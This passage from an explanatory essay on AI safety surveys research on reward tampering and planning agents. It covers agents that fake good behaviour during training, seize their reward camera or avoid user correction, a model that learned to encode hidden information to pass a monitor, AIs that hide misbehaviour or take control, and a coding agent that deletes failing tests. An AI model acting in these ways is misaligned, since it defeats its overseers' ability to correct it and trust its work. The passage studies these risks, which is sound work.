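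Varied testing could fail completely with a planner that understands its situation. Hubinger and colleagues described three conditions under which such a planner would have reason to fake good behaviour. Its goal must extend beyond the next change to its weights, it must know that training could change that goal, and it must expect training to end. More varied tests would then only give it more occasions to fake good behaviour. Developers would have to examine the network itself, as researchers did to read the Sokoban agent's routes, but the goals of a large language model are much harder to read than routes on a grid. The Sokoban agent's plans cover a single puzzle, so there is no sign that it meets any of the three conditions.

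### Why an explicit planner might seize its reward

An explicit planner's goal is easier to find because programmers wrote the score it maximises. But Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that if this score is a reward that reaches the agent through the physical world, a sufficiently advanced agent would probably take control of the reward.

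One thought experiment starts with a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is. A camera reads the number, and a computer passes it to the agent as its reward. The agent's experience fits two explanations equally well: the reward is the number on the box, or the number the camera reads. To find out which is right, the agent could hold a sheet of paper marked 0.9 in front of the camera while the box shows 0.6. If it then receives a reward of 0.9, it can rule out the box explanation.

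From then on, the agent's best plan is to keep a high number in front of the camera and stop anyone from interfering. Even when it is almost certain of its reward, it can use more energy and materials to make interference a little less likely. People also need those resources, for example to grow food.

Developers could try to cancel any reward that the agent got by fooling the camera. In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen pointed out that the agent might then conclude that reward is whatever the camera records while nobody presses the cancel button. The interview also covers the argument's six assumptions.

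| Assumption about the agent | Example of an agent for which it fails |
|---|---|
| It forms theories about what determines its reward, at least as well as people would | A policy made of habits, such as the CoinRun agent |
| It plans rationally when uncertain, and sees the value of finding things out | The same policy, or an agent designed to plan differently |
| It takes the camera explanation seriously | A chess program, for which "winning brings reward" is far simpler than a theory about computers on Earth |
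| Experiments cost it little | An agent that cares only about the next few rewards |
| Some course of action would give it lasting control of its reward | An agent in a sealed enclosure |
| It can defeat people who try to stop it, if winning is possible | An agent less capable than its opponents |

The argument doesn't apply to a trained policy that neither forms theories about reward nor plans, but Cohen expects very capable policies to learn to do both. For example, an agent that regularly faces new video games has to learn what counts as success in each one from something it observes, such as the score on the screen. It could then tamper with whatever it observes. The networks that learned to switch levers did a simple version of this learning, without the tampering.

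Cohen's reply is convincing for agents that must discover their goals as they work. It is less convincing for a policy that receives its task in plain words and no reward afterwards, although Cohen noted that a user's praise could play the same role as a score. Cohen also thought part of the dispute with Turner was about wording. Turner would say that a chess program just wants to win, while Cohen would say that the program is certain reward comes from winning.

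Cohen's proposed safeguards make particular assumptions fail. In one design, the agent works in a sealed room with a human operator, who asks questions and assigns the rewards. The episode ends before the door opens, so nothing the agent does to the outside world can affect the rewards it is trying to maximise. The agent could still manipulate the operator into giving undeserved rewards, and people outside benefit only from what the operator learned.

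### Judging the future by today's reward function

A planner can score a future in two ways. It can predict what reward it will receive then, or it can apply the reward function it has now to the predicted situation. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, showed why the difference affects tampering. If S_t is the state at time t and Θ_t is the reward function installed at that time, a standard planner at time k maximises

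R(S_{k+1}; Θ_{k+1}) + R(S_{k+2}; Θ_{k+2}) + …

while a planner that uses its present function maximises

R(S_{k+1}; Θ_k) + R(S_{k+2}; Θ_k) + …

In the standard version, the agent can raise the total by changing Θ. In the other version, every term uses Θ_k, which the agent can no longer affect.

Their example is a grid where an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the reward function starts out wrong, with +1 for each rock and −1 for each diamond. A user will correct it if the agent passes by. The agent can also step on switches that change the two numbers. With two rocks and one diamond, the plans compare as follows:

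| Plan | Reward the agent would receive at the end | Score by its present function |
|---|---|---|
| Bring in both rocks | 2 | 2 |
| Switch diamonds to +1 and bring in everything | 3 | 1 |
| Let the user correct the function, then bring in the diamond | 1 | −1 |

The standard planner tampers because doing so earns 3, the highest reward available. The planner that uses the present function has no reason to tamper, because by that function the diamond would only make the result worse. But it also avoids the user, because the user's correction would lead it to bring in the diamond later.

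Everitt and colleagues propose a way to avoid this. The agent can plan as if its current function will guide all its later actions, even though someone may change it. The prospect of a correction then doesn't affect its plans, so it neither seeks nor avoids the user. In the example, its function gets corrected and it collects the diamond as intended.

These results need further assumptions. One is that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If an agent could win allies by visibly adopting a friendlier reward function, it would have a reason to do so.

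A planner can still tamper with the present function's inputs. If the function calculates reward from a camera image, the planner can gain by putting a sheet of paper in front of the lens, as in the magic-box experiment. Everitt and colleagues treat this as a problem that needs its own solution. They assume that the system maximises the score its designers specified, so their analysis doesn't cover a learned planner with another goal.

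### Quantilisers

Another approach is to make the search less thorough. Jessica Taylor proposed the *quantiliser*, which starts from a range of ordinary actions, such as those a person might take in the same situation. It ranks them by score and picks at random from the top fraction q, in proportion to how likely each action was to begin with.

This limits the harm even if nobody knows where the score is wrong. The top fraction contains a share q of the original probability, so restricting the choice to it multiplies the probability of each action in it by 1/q. Actions outside it drop to zero. For any kind of harm that can't be negative,

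expected harm of the quantiliser ≤ (1/q) × expected harm of ordinary actions

With q = 0.01, the expected harm is at most 100 times the ordinary level. If one ordinary plan in a million would cause a disaster, the quantiliser's risk is at most one in 10,000. A maximiser choosing from the same plans would always pick the disastrous one if it scored highest.

The earlier example shows how q affects the result. In that example, 30% of a language model's answers are good, and 1% are made up and worthless but get the highest score.

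| Fraction q | Upper limit on the share of inventions | Actual share | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no selection) | 1% | 1% | 5.16 |
| 0.31 | 3.2% | 3.2% | 7.74 |
| 0.1 | 10% | 10% | 7.20 |
| 0.01 | 100% | 100% | 0 |

The bound is exact here because every invention is in the top fraction, but at q = 0.01 it is useless. A quantiliser is safe only if q is large compared with the share of its ordinary actions that are harmful. Best-of-n sampling has a similar limit, since it makes no answer more than n times as likely as it would be in a single sample. Best-of-100 has the same bound as a quantiliser with q = 0.01.

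For long tasks, the quantiliser should choose among whole plans. If it chooses each of ten steps separately with q = 0.1, a particular ten-step plan can become up to ten billion times as likely as it would be from an ordinary actor, compared with up to ten times if it chooses the plan as a whole. The quantiliser also can't find a brilliant plan that no ordinary actor would try, a drawback similar to MONA's.

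### Plans that a language model writes down

A language-model agent can search in plain text by writing several plans, considering what might go wrong with each and carrying out the one it judges best. The score is not written in the code. The goal comes from the prompt, the model's training or something it wrote earlier, and the same network proposes and judges the plans. In the checklist experiment, written reflection was enough to move models from failing honestly to falsifying records.

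The advantage of this kind of search is that people, or another program, can read a plan before the agent acts on it. Farquhar and colleagues showed how training can destroy this advantage. In their third experiment, a model rewrote loan applications and then decided whether to accept them. The applicant's nationality helped to predict the outcome, but a monitor checked the rewritten text for mentions of it. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to encode the nationality secretly, pass the monitor and use the code in its decision. This did not happen with MONA, because MONA does not reward the first step for improving the result of the second.

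Developers can use a monitor to block bad plans and investigate them. If they also train the model to pass the monitor's checks, they may get a model whose reasoning only looks harmless. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, by Alex Mallen, warns that repeated training against visible misbehaviour can favour AIs that hide it, including schemers with long-term goals.

Mallen's main concern is AIs that seek reward or something close to it, such as being the model that developers deploy. These AIs are safer than schemers in some respects. Their desires are often easy to satisfy, separate copies don't share a goal, and their misbehaviour tends to show early because they have no reason to wait. Mallen nevertheless describes four ways they could contribute to a catastrophe.

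The most immediate danger is work that looks good only where someone checks it. Researchers can often test work on making AI more capable by running an experiment, but the quality of safety research is harder to measure. An AI that pursues approval could speed up capabilities research while producing safety plans that only look convincing. Better grading would help, especially late in training, and a reward-seeking AI might adapt to it quickly because it only needs to learn what the new grader rewards.

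An AI's goals could change while it works. One copy might adopt an ambitious goal during a difficult project and pass it on to other copies through shared notes or code. To guard against this, developers can restrict communication channels they can't read and keep testing the AI after release. Outsiders or another AI could also bribe a reward-seeking AI by promising it future reward. Developers could make such bribes less tempting by reliably giving the AI most of what it wants as long as it shows no sign of dangerous behaviour.

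Finally, a far more capable AI might decide that taking control is a surer way to get its reward than relying on people. Mallen has doubts about this, because an AI that powerful may no longer seek reward in this limited sense. The analysis is openly speculative, but Mallen's concern about superficial work doesn't depend on the AI having a secret plan or being able to overpower anyone.

### Whether the old arguments apply to current systems

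In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that a reinforcement-learning agent's final goal, if it has one, is to maximise future reward. Such an agent would therefore probably seize its reward signal once it understood the world well enough to do so. Turner and the interpretability researcher Nora Belrose argue that arguments like this don't apply to policy-gradient training, which uses reward only to scale weight updates. Turner added that the researchers who first described reinforcement learning as training agents to maximise reward had not studied what PPO does to large language models.

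One critic replied that Bostrom had explicitly described programs that learn to evaluate situations, which are closer to AlphaZero than to REINFORCE. Gwern thought it implausible that model-free learning alone would produce general intelligence. Others expected developers to add planning themselves. A capable language model needs little more than an instruction and the right tools to make and carry out a plan.

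Quintin Pope objected that appealing to future algorithms can excuse people from ever learning from present ones, and that the core of reinforcement learning had changed little in three decades. He also cited research in which agents trained only on fixed records of past behaviour did surprisingly well even when their rewards were badly wrong. The critic answered that such agents are safe because they stay close to the recorded behaviour, whereas developers want AI that can do new things.

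The critics are right that the way a network was trained doesn't settle whether it will plan. Turner does not dispute this, and has worried about people turning language models into agents and giving them large projects. But the old argument depends on a planner that chooses by expected reward, and showing that capable agents will plan doesn't show that they will choose this way. During training, o3's behaviour came to depend more on what it believed graders wanted, which gives the critics some support.

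Steven Byrnes's account of planners with learned value functions shows how much the danger can depend on an agent's design. Such a planner judges tampering with its reward by its present values, much like the agent with the present reward function. It may predict that tampering would bring a huge reward and still reject the plan, as a person may refuse a drug they expect to enjoy. This protection could disappear if the planner once tampered by accident, because the reward would then raise the learned value of tampering again.

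### Where habits and plans come apart

An agent can do serious harm without any plan. A coding agent that has learned to delete a failing test in one of every thousand tasks would do it 10,000 times in ten million tasks. Learned habits can also be elaborate. In the loan experiment, training alone could account for the secret code.

Habits and plans that earned the same reward in training lead to different behaviour only when the robot's circumstances change. In this table, the learned planner's goal is to get dirt under something, and the explicit search maximises the camera's score.

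| Change in the home | Stored habit | Learned planner | Explicit search |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Hides dirt under the rug | Hides dirt under the rug | Hides dirt under the rug |
| The owner removes the rug | Pushes dirt to where the rug was | Uses the sofa instead | Uses the sofa instead |
| A new camera detects hidden dirt | Keeps hiding dirt | Keeps hiding dirt | Sweeps the dirt up |
| The robot gets an arm that can reach the camera | Ignores the camera | Ignores the camera | May cover the lens |

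When the rug is gone, the habit leaves a pile of dirt that the owner will probably notice. Both planners still do the wrong thing competently, so their failure is harder to see and could be much worse. The new camera corrects only the explicit search, and the arm is dangerous only when combined with that search.

Real systems won't be so easy to classify. A large collection of habits can cover many situations that look new, and the robot might use habits for sweeping but search in unusual situations. Developers would have to make several such changes in a setting where a covered lens does no harm before they could tell which remedy the robot needs.
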